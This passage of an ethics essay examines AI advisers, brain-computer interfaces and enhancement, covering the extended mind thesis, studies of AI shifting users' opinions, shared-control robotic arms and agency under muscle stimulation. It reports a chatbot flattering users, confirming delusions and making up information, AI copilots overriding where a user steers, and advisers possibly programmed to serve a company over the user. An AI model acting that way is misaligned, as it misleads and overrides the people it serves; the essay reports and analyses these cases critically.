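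On the extended mind thesis, an object can become part of a person's mind only if it meets Clark's conditions of reliable availability, easy access and "more or less" automatic endorsement. An ordinary encyclopaedia on a shelf doesn't meet all three. Erler and Müller imagine that Theodore carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. One could then say that Theodore himself reasons authentically whenever the adviser does. They point out that this reply is only as strong as the thesis.

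It would be a poor defence even if the thesis were true, because automatic endorsement also stops Theodore from checking the advice. Suppose an update makes his adviser give too little weight to promises. If he still examined its reasons, he might notice, but his endorsement would no longer be automatic, and the adviser would be less clearly part of his mind. If he accepts everything, the adviser counts as part of his mind, and the update changes his judgment overnight without his knowledge. A defender of AI advice therefore can't claim both that an adviser is part of Theodore's mind and that he will override it when it is wrong.

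People endorse most of their memories automatically, and nobody thinks this makes them helpless. They correct a memory when it conflicts with what they see or with what someone else remembers. Clark's phrase "more or less" leaves room for similar corrections to a device. That may be enough for a museum's address, because if the address is wrong, Otto will find out when he gets there. But if Theodore's adviser persuades him that it is acceptable to break a promise, he may never encounter anything that contradicts the advice.

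Another difference is that Otto wrote the notebook himself, so he had already accepted its contents. Clark and Chalmers considered making such past endorsement a further condition, though they weren't sure it was necessary. Otto's notebook would meet that condition, but an adviser that produces a new moral judgment would not, because Theodore has never considered that judgment before.

### Evidence that advice changes its user

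Theodore is imaginary, but experiments show that AI can change what people say and think. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

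The change in the survey is the more worrying of the two because the survey asked people what they themselves thought. A hurried writer might accept a suggested sentence she only half believes and keep her own view, but the survey answers changed too, so the assistant had apparently affected more than people's wording.

*Who's in Charge?* describes work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair their relationships after a conflict. It also describes two randomised trials of longer AI use that found no clear lasting benefit to psychological and social well-being, although people in one of them, by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, readily followed the AI's personal advice.

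In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries and statistics. One model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm and looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

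| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

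Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. They also rated conditions that might make harm more likely and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in roughly one conversation in 300.

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Nora's conversation about her father would belong to one of the riskier groups.

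Claude sometimes misled people by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, or by claiming to know what could not be known, such as another person's feelings. It seldom misled them by inventing things. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including the wording, the emojis and when to send them, and appeared to use the scripts unchanged. A few later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

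### How much the Anthropic study can establish

"Potential" is a much weaker word than "harm". The researchers compare this potential with a doctor's. She controls a patient's access to treatment and shapes how he understands his illness, so she could easily override his judgment, but a good doctor doesn't. Likewise, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message might get exactly what she wanted to say.

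The estimates of actual harm, by contrast, are probably too low. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so if Nora followed bad advice and regretted it a month later, they would know only if she said so in the same conversation. They found no distorted value judgments in this sample, but they warn against concluding that there were none, since people may not notice such a change for years.

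The ratings are also rough. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Claude models were also judging Claude's conversations, so they may have missed flattery that resembled their own. Other chatbots behave differently and have different users, so their rates could be quite different.

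In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, potential harms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users might have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or people with such troubles might have become a larger share of those who leave ratings.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But they did so much less often than average when they had acted against their own values, perhaps because many of them already regretted it. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore get some warning about messages users wished they hadn't sent, but positive feedback on conversations that left them with false beliefs they still held.

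### Influence that survives reflection

Good advice is supposed to change people, so a change of mind doesn't by itself show that someone has lost authenticity. It matters more whether they would still accept the change if they knew how it came about. Suppose Nora's adviser shows her research on accidents in the home, and after reading it she decides that her father needs more care than she had thought. She can explain what changed her mind and would probably be glad it did.

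Now suppose she asks a chatbot to polish an email to her brother, and it writes that their father is "no longer coping". She sends the email, repeats the phrase to friends, and within a week believes it. If someone pointed out that the phrase came from the chatbot, which knew almost nothing about him, she might well give up the belief. This second influence bypassed her reflection, even though she reached the same conclusion and it may be correct.

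Her approval is still not a perfect test. *Who's in Charge?* found that most users who had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them kept believing them. Such a user might reflect sincerely on Claude's influence and be grateful for it, because she would be judging it by beliefs Claude had helped form. A fair test needs accurate facts and a standpoint the adviser has not shaped, such as a friend's views or what she herself wrote a year earlier.

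Giubilini and Savulescu see an advantage in advisers that are external to the person. If a drug altered a person's moral dispositions, she would have to judge the result with those altered dispositions, whereas she can examine software as something separate from herself. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because she would judge the software's advice by the same principles she had given it. If the adviser gradually changes her principles, she loses even this limited advantage.

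Existing studies can only partly distinguish the two kinds of influence. Anthropic's study can detect some of the influence that users reject, because those users say so. At the reported rate, about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations contained signs that users had acted against their own values. The study cannot show whether the many satisfied users had thought about Claude's advice or merely liked it.

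The writing experiment gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled which assistant people got. If everyone had weighed the arguments on both sides, the side the assistant favoured should have mattered little. But some writers may have met a good argument they hadn't considered, while others may have absorbed an opinion by typing it, and a difference between group averages can't distinguish these two effects. Researchers could learn more by telling writers afterwards that the assistant was one-sided, showing them the opposing case, and asking for their opinions again a week later.

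## Can a device joined to the brain or body act in place of its user?

Nora can take a week to think about an adviser's recommendation on her phone, but a device that moves her hand may act within a fraction of a second of her decision, or before she has made one. Agency is the part of autonomy that these devices put most at risk.

Causing a movement is different from having a sense of agency over it, which is the feeling of having caused it. Experimenters can separate the two with a few electrodes and a touchscreen. A user who feels in control may be right, but the feeling doesn't prove that she caused the movement.

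### From intention to movement

Imagine that Ruth, whose arms and legs are paralysed, wants to pick up a cup of tea with a robotic arm. She wears an EEG cap and steers the arm left by trying to move her left leg, which produces a brain signal even though the leg stays still. AI can change almost every stage between her wish and the arm's movement.

| Stage | What happens | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
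| Intention | Ruth decides to pick up the cup and tries to move her left leg | Nothing, unless the device can also stimulate her brain |
| Recording | The cap picks up a weak signal mixed with noise | Filter out whatever it classifies as noise |
| Decoding | A trained model estimates which way she wants to go | Fill in what the recording leaves unclear |
| Inferring the goal | Another model estimates which object she wants | Correct her course towards that object |
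| Movement | Motors move the arm and close its grip | Finish the grasp for her, or override her to avoid a collision |
| Feedback | Ruth watches the arm and adjusts | Give her adjustment more or less weight |

Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a system of this kind in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Sangjoon Lee, another member of the team, explains in Hart's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that the AI infers what the user wants by combining the decoder's current output with the user's earlier commands, the demands of the task and, for example, video of the robotic arm.

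Even the decoder can respond to something other than the user's intention. People tend to look where they want to go, and eye movements produce electrical signals that an EEG cap picks up. A decoder that learned to follow those signals would send the arm towards whatever Ruth looked at, including a cup she had decided to leave alone. Johannes Lee's team guarded against this during training by showing each instruction, such as "Left Leg", at a screen position unrelated to the movement, so that eye direction gave the decoder no useful clue. When the researchers tried to work out the position from the decoder's internal activity, they did no better than chance.

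Powered prostheses and exoskeletons go through similar stages, though many read muscle signals or joint movements instead of brain activity. Muscle stimulators, and brain implants that can alter brain activity, can also produce a movement or mood that the user never intended. This is one reason safety writers worry about misaligned AI gaining access to these devices.

### How a person and an AI share control

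In shared control, a device's movement depends partly on the user's command and partly on an AI's estimate of what she wants. The simplest version is a weighted average:

command = (1 − *a*) × user + *a* × AI

Here −1 means full speed left, +1 means full speed right, and *a* is the AI's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose Ruth signals left, the AI infers that she wants to go right, and *a* is 0.7:

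command = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = +0.4

The arm moves right at 40% of full speed, against Ruth's command. Trying harder doesn't help, because she is already signalling as strongly as the system allows. To override it, she needs a way to stop the arm or lower *a* that doesn't go through the average.

Setting *a* above 0.5 may still serve Ruth, because the "user" in the formula is only the decoder's reading of her intention, and the decoder can be wrong. Suppose it tells left from right correctly 70% of the time, the AI infers her aim correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 movements in every 100. On 27 of those, the decoder has misread Ruth and the AI is right. On the other 7, the AI overrides a command she gave. With *a* at 0.7, the arm goes the way she wants 90 times in 100 instead of 70, and most people in her position would probably accept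 that trade-off.

The 7 failures are unlikely to be random, though. An AI that infers goals from context and past behaviour will do best when Ruth wants what she usually wants. If she drinks tea every afternoon, it is most likely to misread her on the afternoon when she would rather push the cup away. That failure may matter to her more than all the others, but it will hardly change an average taken over many ordinary movements.

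Real systems are more complex than the formula. The AI's share can rise as it becomes more confident or as the arm gets closer to an object, and the command has to cover several directions and a grip as well as left and right. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems that, instead of blending commands, wait for a particular mental state and then carry out a whole programmed action, so *a* in effect jumps from 0 to 1. More cautious devices may only pass sensor information to the user, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*. The review found that designers have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, avoiding obstacles and partly automatic navigation.

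Everyday tasks push designers towards more automation. *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022) describes two robotic limbs that a person uses to eat. The limbs can move in many more directions at once than a user could easily command one by one. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (Crea, Nann and colleagues, 2018) combines brain and eye signals with an exoskeleton that uses vision to guide the wearer's arm. If the exoskeleton moved in a way the wearer did not intend, it would move her own arm, and she could not simply back away from it.

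Users don't always want the version that performs best. The journal editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a study in which more automation reduced people's workload without making them less accurate. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, even though highly automated systems can outperform direct control by the brain. These users may have enjoyed steering, and may also have valued being able to do something the designers hadn't planned for, which a score on a fixed task would not measure.

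### The UCLA copilot experiment

The UCLA team tested its AI copilots with four people, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. In the first task, the participants steered a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second. With AI help, the paralysed participant performed 3.9 times as well as without it, and the others performed 2.1 times as well, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the second task, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions on a table. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with AI and could not complete the task without it.

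In a simpler test, participants moved one block at a time. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the AI copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three together went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63. The copilot helped considerably, but the paralysed participant, who needed it most, still failed in more than two-thirds of his attempts with it.

The participants steered the arm across the table, and software set its height. Whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of an available block or marked position, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block. The AI could therefore do something a participant did not intend if he steered the hand too close to the wrong block. The blocks stood at least 12 centimetres apart, which made this less likely, but participants sometimes put a block in the wrong place. They could then pick it up and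 try again, although a similar mistake with a cup of hot tea would be harder to correct.

An earlier version relied more on the AI's estimate of the user's goal. In four of the paralysed participant's seven trials with the full set of blocks, the arm acted on a nearby block or position only if it also ranked highest in a calculation that included the direction he was steering. Twice he brought the arm to a marked position and it failed to put the block down, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one instead. In these cases, the AI's estimate overrode where he had steered. In later trials the arm acted on any goal within reach, which removed this kind of conflict by relying less on the AI's estimate of what he might want.

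Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the research, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". This fairly describes the task as a whole, since the participant chose where to steer, but it is less accurate for the end of the movement, when the arm acted without waiting for a further command.

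Fernández also points out that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The researchers had tested two other people with paralysis for a day each, but those participants' brain signals did not distinguish the attempted leg movements well enough, so the results apply to people whose signals a decoder can already read fairly well. The setting also made the AI's task unusually easy, because its camera system looked for small cubes and crosses, which were the only goals on the table. Ruth's kitchen contains hundreds of objects, and she may want to do several different things with each of them.

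### Claiming movements that a machine made

The UCLA participants could see when the arm picked up the wrong block, but help that produces the right result is harder to notice. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Nathan Evans and colleagues had people control a BCI and sometimes showed them a different movement from the one the computer had decoded. People usually felt less in control when the two differed. But when the movement they saw corrected one they had controlled poorly, they could take credit for the correction and feel strongly in control, and the feeling could even grow with the size of the correction.

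A device can also act through a person's own finger. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used electrical muscle stimulation, which makes a muscle contract by passing a current through the skin. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen as fast as they could whenever a target appeared. At a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after, a pulse made the finger tap. After each tap, participants rated their sense of agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

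When the pulse came at the same moment as the target, the finger tapped much sooner than anyone could have reacted, and people gave an average rating of only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average was 6.81, but the device no longer made them faster. In between, people gained time and often still felt that they had made the tap. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings. With the sign set so that a larger gain lowers the score, it is

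*A* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

where *g* is the number of milliseconds gained and *A* is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for a gain of 160. The researchers settled on 80 milliseconds as a compromise. Someone who normally takes 280 milliseconds to tap needs the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appears, because the device and the muscle take about 40 milliseconds to respond:

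280 − 80 − 40 = 160

So the stimulation preserves the feeling of control only in part, and individual taps varied widely around the average.

A second experiment, with 12 new people, tested whether the person or the device was moving the finger. Using the 160-millisecond timing, it compared taps when people tried to tap with taps when they relaxed and let the device move the finger. Speed did not differ significantly, which suggests that the device was making the tap in both cases. But people's average rating of how responsible they felt for the tap was 1.1 when they relaxed and significantly higher when they tried to tap. They felt responsible for the movement because they had meant to make it, although the device had moved the finger before they could. One participant in the first experiment said afterwards, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (electrical muscle stimulation).

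The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused an action if they intended it just beforehand, if the result fits the intention, and if they can see no other cause. A device that correctly guesses what its user intends and acts at the right moment can meet all three conditions. Li and colleagues ask whether an exoskeleton that moves before its wearer intends it to is helping her or taking control. The wearer may therefore be badly placed to answer.

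### Why feeling in control isn't enough

Kasahara's participants had only one thing to do, so the device could hardly trigger an action they didn't intend. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to tap as fast as possible when a green light came on and to keep still when a red one did. With Kasahara's method, the device sent its pulse at a set time whatever the colour.

The researchers compared this with their own device, which waits for the user's muscle to become electrically active. That happens after the user has committed to moving, shortly before the finger moves. The device then stimulates the muscle, making it contract faster than it would have naturally.

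| | Pulse at a set time | Pulse triggered by the muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with the correct response | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Sense of agency, green light (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Sense of agency, red light (1 to 7) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Average reaction time, green light | 232 ms | 242 ms |

Half the lights were red, so tapping every time would have scored 50%. People using the set-time device did hardly better, because they could rarely resist the pulse even when they knew they were supposed to keep still.

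The red-light ratings show that people notice when a device openly acts against them, so losing the feeling of control is a useful warning that something has gone wrong. But people also feel in control when a machine acts for them and correctly predicts what they want, so the feeling is weak evidence that they are in control. If Ruth's arm always does what she wants, she can't tell from the feeling whether she is steering it or the AI is predicting what she wants. The arm's maker could raise *a* from 0.3 to 0.9 in an update, and on a normal day she might notice only that the arm had improved.

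The warning can also come too late. Participants felt the loss of control after the finger had tapped, when they could no longer prevent it. Some gave up within a few dozen trials, since paying attention made almost no difference to what the device did. One said they "just stopped paying attention" on the red-light trials, and another would "just go loose" because the pulse was coming anyway.

Neither experiment covers intentions that are still forming. If Ruth reaches towards two similar cups before settling on one, an AI might choose for her and deliver the cup just when she expects it, and she could easily believe that she had picked it. Psychologists have found that people rationalise choices after making them, and Kasahara and colleagues think muscle stimulation could force a choice that its user would later justify as her own. They removed all choice from their experiments to keep this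 effect out of the results, so it is not known how often it would happen. The effect would be trivial with cups, but in a device that helped someone select words or people to call, it would affect authenticity as well as agency.

A better test of control would have the user do something the AI doesn't predict. Researchers could ask Ruth to change her mind halfway to the cup, or to reach for an object she has never wanted before, and record how often and how quickly the arm does what she intends. A device that passed would deserve more trust than one whose users only said they felt in charge. The red-light trials are a simple version of this test.

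Tanaka's muscle-triggered device did much better on the red-light task because its user makes the decision, though it still went off by mistake on some red-light trials. In a task without red lights, it made people about 23 milliseconds faster than they were unaided, much less than the 80 that Kasahara and colleagues aimed for. In *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025), a magnetic coil stimulates the brain too weakly to cause a movement but enough to prepare it to react. This preserved more of the sense of agency than muscle stimulation did, but according to *Myo Action*, the speed gain is only 8 milliseconds and nobody has tested the technique on decisions. On this limited evidence, the devices that leave the most to users also speed them up the least.

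Body-worn aids do not necessarily make their users dependent, either. In *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021), people who had trained with well-timed stimulation still reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster immediately after the researchers removed the device. The improvement was tiny, but the training had not eroded their unaided skill.

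### What people with brain implants report

People live with an implant for months or years, far longer than the hour or so that a laboratory task lasts. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had taken part in the first human trial of an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The device only gave advice, but it still affected how they saw themselves. Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives, since a warning can let someone sit down or put off a bath. But the implant could also cause severe distress, with feelings of lost control and of no longer being the same person.

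For the earlier paper *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert and a different group of colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation. Some felt estranged from themselves after the operation. A deep brain stimulator can alter brain activity, so it could in principle have changed their moods and motives directly. But the disease, its drugs and the experience of suddenly recovering abilities they had learned to live without can also change moods and motives, so the interviews can't establish how much was due to the stimulation.

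These interviews included too few people to show much about how common each reaction is, but they do show that the same kind of implant can make one person feel more like herself and another less. They are also a further reason not to treat feelings as a measure of control. A woman whose tremor has gone may be able to do far more of what she chooses and still feel like a stranger to herself. Her distress deserves attention, but neither distress nor contentment settles whether a patient has kept her agency.

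### Paralysed users and healthy ones

Without an AI-assisted device, a paralysed person often has no control at all or must wait for somebody else's help. According to Vance, Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, spent eight years in a wheelchair before his implant, depending on his family for care they could barely afford. "I just draw in resources," Arbaugh told him, "and give nothing out." Sangjoon Lee expects devices with AI copilots to let people do everyday tasks that now require constant help from caregivers.

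This is a strong reply to the worry about lost agency. A carer who brings Ruth her tea also has to guess what she wants, and may guess wrong or be in another room. Even an arm that overrules her on 7 movements in 100 lets her carry out many choices that would otherwise depend on someone else. The paralysed UCLA participant could not have made any of his 10 successful movements with the cap alone, so he gained some agency, if agency means the ability to act on one's choices.

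The reply supports having the device, but not every way of designing it. Once Ruth has an AI-assisted arm, it should be compared with the same arm under better rules, such as one that pauses before closing its grip or has a reliable stop command. Those rules matter more because she needs the arm. She can't easily put it aside if she dislikes how it behaves, and she may depend on its maker to change it.

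The argument is much weaker for healthy people. Three of the four UCLA participants had no impairment and still improved with AI help, but only compared with their own performance using an EEG cap without it. A healthy person can already control a cursor quickly and precisely with a mouse. The AI was making up for a poor connection, so the result doesn't show that it would raise anyone's abilities above the normal range. We also can't assume that healthy users would react to an implant as Gilbert's patients did, since many of those patients' hopes and fears came from their illness.

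The findings on the sense of agency carry over more directly, because the people in the muscle stimulation experiments had working hands. They were mostly in their twenties and only tapped a screen or a sensor, so the exact timings may not hold for lifting a box or driving. But there is no obvious reason healthy people would become better at telling their own movements from a machine's when the task gets more complicated.

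A healthy worker in a powered exoskeleton also has more to lose than Ruth does if the device misjudges its wearer's intention. Suppose the suit predicts that the worker is about to lift a crate, and starts to straighten her back just as she notices a colleague's hand under the crate. She would have stopped if she had not been wearing the suit.

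## Who controls an enhancement, and can people refuse it?

A worker whose exoskeleton misreads her movements may be wearing it only because her employer insists. Its maker decides how it behaves and how long it keeps working. Refusing the suit at the start or giving it up later can be difficult, even when nobody uses force.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II for people who had gone blind from retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. Its 60 electrodes sat on the retina and gave users crude black-and-white vision. According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, one user could see the stripes of a crosswalk again. European regulators approved the device in 2011, and the FDA approved it in 2013 under an exemption for rare conditions, which requires evidence of probable benefit instead of full proof that a device works.

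Second Sight's sales were poor. Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) report in *Orphan medical devices* that the company stopped production in 2019 and shrank drastically in March 2020, leaving about 300 to 350 people without maintenance or software updates. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* puts the number above 350. Some users went blind again. Neither European nor American rules obliged the company to keep supplying them.

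According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used such an implant for four years when it suddenly beeped and shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway. The patches of light and dark she had been seeing disappeared. A fully supported device could also fail without warning, but its owner could expect the maker to try to repair it.

A successor company later resumed limited support, partly with leftover components. Akodad and colleagues call the patients' position a hold-up problem. A patient can compare devices or decline them all before surgery, but afterwards she can't buy parts from a competitor, and the maker can leave the market whenever it stops making money.

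Sandberg, who defends people's right to modify their own bodies, regards a working bionic eye as part of its user, so he considers losing it much more serious than losing a gadget. He concludes that someone who can't control her own body parts, natural or artificial, doesn't control herself. But he sees little use in telling a bankrupt company that it has a duty to its patients. He wants people to consent to the business arrangements behind an implant as well as to its medical effects.

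Volunteers in research trials can lose a device even if its maker is thriving. *The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression in which participants who had benefited from the implant could keep it only if they or a donor paid. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* points out that insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental. *Consent in flux* cites a study of 44 researchers and patients that found no clear standard for whether participants should keep their implants when a trial ends.

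A patient who gives up an implant may not return to her earlier condition. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) call these devices "dependence-creating" and warn that withdrawing support can cause rapid deterioration and rebound effects. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer recalls the shock of a paralysed man who had trained long and hard to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton and had to stop when the trial ended. Another developer was reluctant to blame companies, because researchers tell volunteers many times that they may not benefit. That is fair warning that a device might not work, but it hardly prepares volunteers to lose one that has helped them.

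### Updates, subscriptions and steering

A provider also has power over the people it continues to serve. Suppose Ruth's robotic arm needs a monthly subscription and the price doubles. Another company's arm might be cheaper, but its decoder would have to learn her brain signals, and she would have to practise again. Her provider can therefore raise the price to roughly the point where switching would be worth the effort. It can also change how the arm behaves through an update, and she may be unable to keep the old version.

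Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to favour its own interests, or those of its business partners, over the user's values. Brain recordings might make this easier. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) argues that trade in such data could change people's sense of autonomy and identity. A headset that could detect when its wearer was tired might show her an offer when she was least likely to resist it. Today's headsets may be too unreliable for this, but consent forms would offer little protection against better ones. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90% of internet users agreed to terms of service they hadn't read.

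A hacker could gain the same access without anyone's agreement. Erler and Müller distinguish stealing brain data, seizing a device that a BCI controls, and altering what a BCI with write access sends to the brain. Ruth might notice if a hacker blackmailed her with stolen data, but if he nudged her arm slightly off course, she might think she had aimed badly, since people can't reliably tell their own movements from a machine's.

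### When a rival enhances

People can also feel compelled to enhance because others have done so. Ana and Ben are equally good analysts competing for a bonus worth 10 points, so each can expect 5 on average. A brain interface would make either faster, but the fees and lost independence would take away 3 points. If only one gets the interface, that person wins the bonus, but if both do, their chances are equal again. In each cell of the table, Ana's result comes first.

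| | Ben stays as he is | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays as she is** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ana enhances** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben doesn't enhance, Ana does better by enhancing (7 points against 5). If he does, she still does better by enhancing (2 against 0). Ben reasons the same way, so both buy the device and end up with 2 points each, instead of the 5 they would each have had if neither had enhanced. Neither has gained an advantage over the other, and both now depend on the company that sold them the device.

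The company can exploit this. If it raises the cost from 3 points to 4.9, Ana and Ben will each be left with only 0.1, but neither will give up the device alone, because that would mean getting nothing.

The trap depends on how much of the benefit is relative. Let *r* be what a person gains by enhancing at a rival's expense (5 points here), *b* the benefit she gets whatever her rival does, and *c* the cost. Both will enhance, and both will regret the result, when

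*b* < *c* < *b* + *r*

In the example, *b* is zero, so the condition 0 < 3 < 5 holds. Now suppose the interface also relieves the strain of the work, which is worth 4 points to each of them. Both still enhance, but each ends up with 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, which is better than before. The argument fails here because the benefit is no longer only relative.

The model also assumes that the bonus is fixed, that Ana and Ben are equally able, and that they can't make a binding agreement to stay as they are. Doping rules are such an agreement for athletes, but they work only as well as the tests. An employer could probably detect a headset in the office, but not a chatbot on somebody's phone at home. The table includes only Ana and Ben. If they were surgeons and the device prevented mistakes, their patients would benefit even if neither surgeon got ahead.

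### Levin's objection to voluntary enhancement

Transhumanists usually answer fears of coercion by saying that enhancement should be voluntary. They say this separates them from early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted the state to decide. In *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Susan Levin argues that transhumanists' own reasons for enhancement undermine their commitment to keeping it voluntary.

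Transhumanists answer the comparison with eugenics by treating a decision as legitimate when it reflects the values of the person making it, so declining an enhancement is as acceptable as choosing one. But Levin says their case for enhancement relies on utilitarian reasoning, which judges choices by how much well-being they produce overall. By that standard, someone who refuses a beneficial enhancement has made the wrong choice and may have harmed others. Transhumanists often compare enhancing intelligence to vaccines, fluoride in water and seatbelt laws. Governments require many such measures, so the comparison suggests that they could require enhancement too.

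Levin's clearest example is Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's proposal to enhance people's altruism and sense of justice, which they consider morally required to prevent human extinction. The proposal would work only if nobody could opt out, since a single malicious person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Levin also reads Bostrom as favouring pressure through insurance, health care and education to prepare society for legal requirements.

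Levin's objection is weaker against people who think the law should not enforce every moral duty. Savulescu and Guy Kahane, for example, hold that parents ought to choose the child with the best prospects, but that the law should not force them to. Levin doubts that a utilitarian can maintain this distinction. A utilitarian could defend it by arguing that governments would make worse choices than parents or would abuse the power. But Levin has still found a real weakness, because a freedom defended on those grounds would lose its justification if mandates began to work well. Sandberg's argument avoids this problem by starting from a right over one's own body, which includes a right to refuse.

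Technoprogressives such as James Hughes would add equal access, so that nobody has to choose between paying for an enhancement and falling behind. In Ana and Ben's case, a public subsidy would make it less likely that only one of them could afford the device, but it would also make enhancing more attractive to both. If the subsidy cut the cost from 3 points to 1 and both enhanced, each would finish with 4 points. That is more than the 2 they would get if both enhanced at full cost, but less than if neither had enhanced.

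A protected right to refuse would stop Ana's employer from ordering her to use the device, but she could still lose the bonus. To prevent that, the law would have to restrict rewards for enhanced performance. That restriction would be reasonable if the device only moved a bonus from one analyst to another, but much harder to defend if Ana were a surgeon and enhanced surgeons saved more lives.

### Headbands in schools and offices

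A child whose school adopts a brain-monitoring headband has even less freedom to refuse than an employee, because she can't easily change schools. BrainCo, whose EEG headband some Chinese schools tried, says teachers can use its attention data to design games that train pupils to concentrate. Erler and Müller note that others have questioned this claim. Even a headband that measured attention correctly might not distinguish a pupil's attention to her lesson from attention to her phone.

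The headband might still change her behaviour because, as Erler and Müller point out, a pupil who knows that adults are watching her score may try harder even if the score is wrong. In that case the effect would come from the surveillance, and the brain reading would add little. Pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could get lower scores and unfair punishments, although a careful school might use the same data to notice that they needed help.

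Erler and Müller don't think requiring a removable headset is always wrong. Teachers already watch for distracted pupils, and employers make staff attend training. But a training course ends, whereas a headset can monitor a worker all day and leave a permanent record. She can keep her disagreement with a course to herself, but she can't hide a wandering mind from a headset that accurately detects it. Erler and Müller take this concern seriously and ask whether people have a right to let their minds wander at work, as part of a wider freedom from unwanted interference with their brains.

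They also argue that an employer should reward performance instead of attention, because some people work better distracted than others do focused. This would remove one reason for a worker to fear the headset. Her employer could still use the readings constructively, perhaps by changing the room temperature or allowing naps. But if her pay depends only on the quality of her work, the employer has a weaker case for making her wear the headset.

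### Soldiers and the speed of machines

Soldiers have the least freedom to refuse, because they are expected to obey orders. A soldier might formally agree to an implant while fearing that refusing would hurt her career, and she may not be able to have it removed when she leaves the military. Erler and Müller expect such pressure to matter most in the armed forces and see little sign that civilians will be forced to accept surgical implants in the near future.

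American and Chinese forces are reportedly interested in BCIs that would let soldiers communicate silently and make decisions faster. BCIs might also let soldiers steer drone swarms by thought, and those that stimulate the brain might suppress fear or pain. The argument for augmenting operators is that machines increasingly set the pace of combat, and if people can't keep up, commanders will be tempted to leave them out of decisions altogether.

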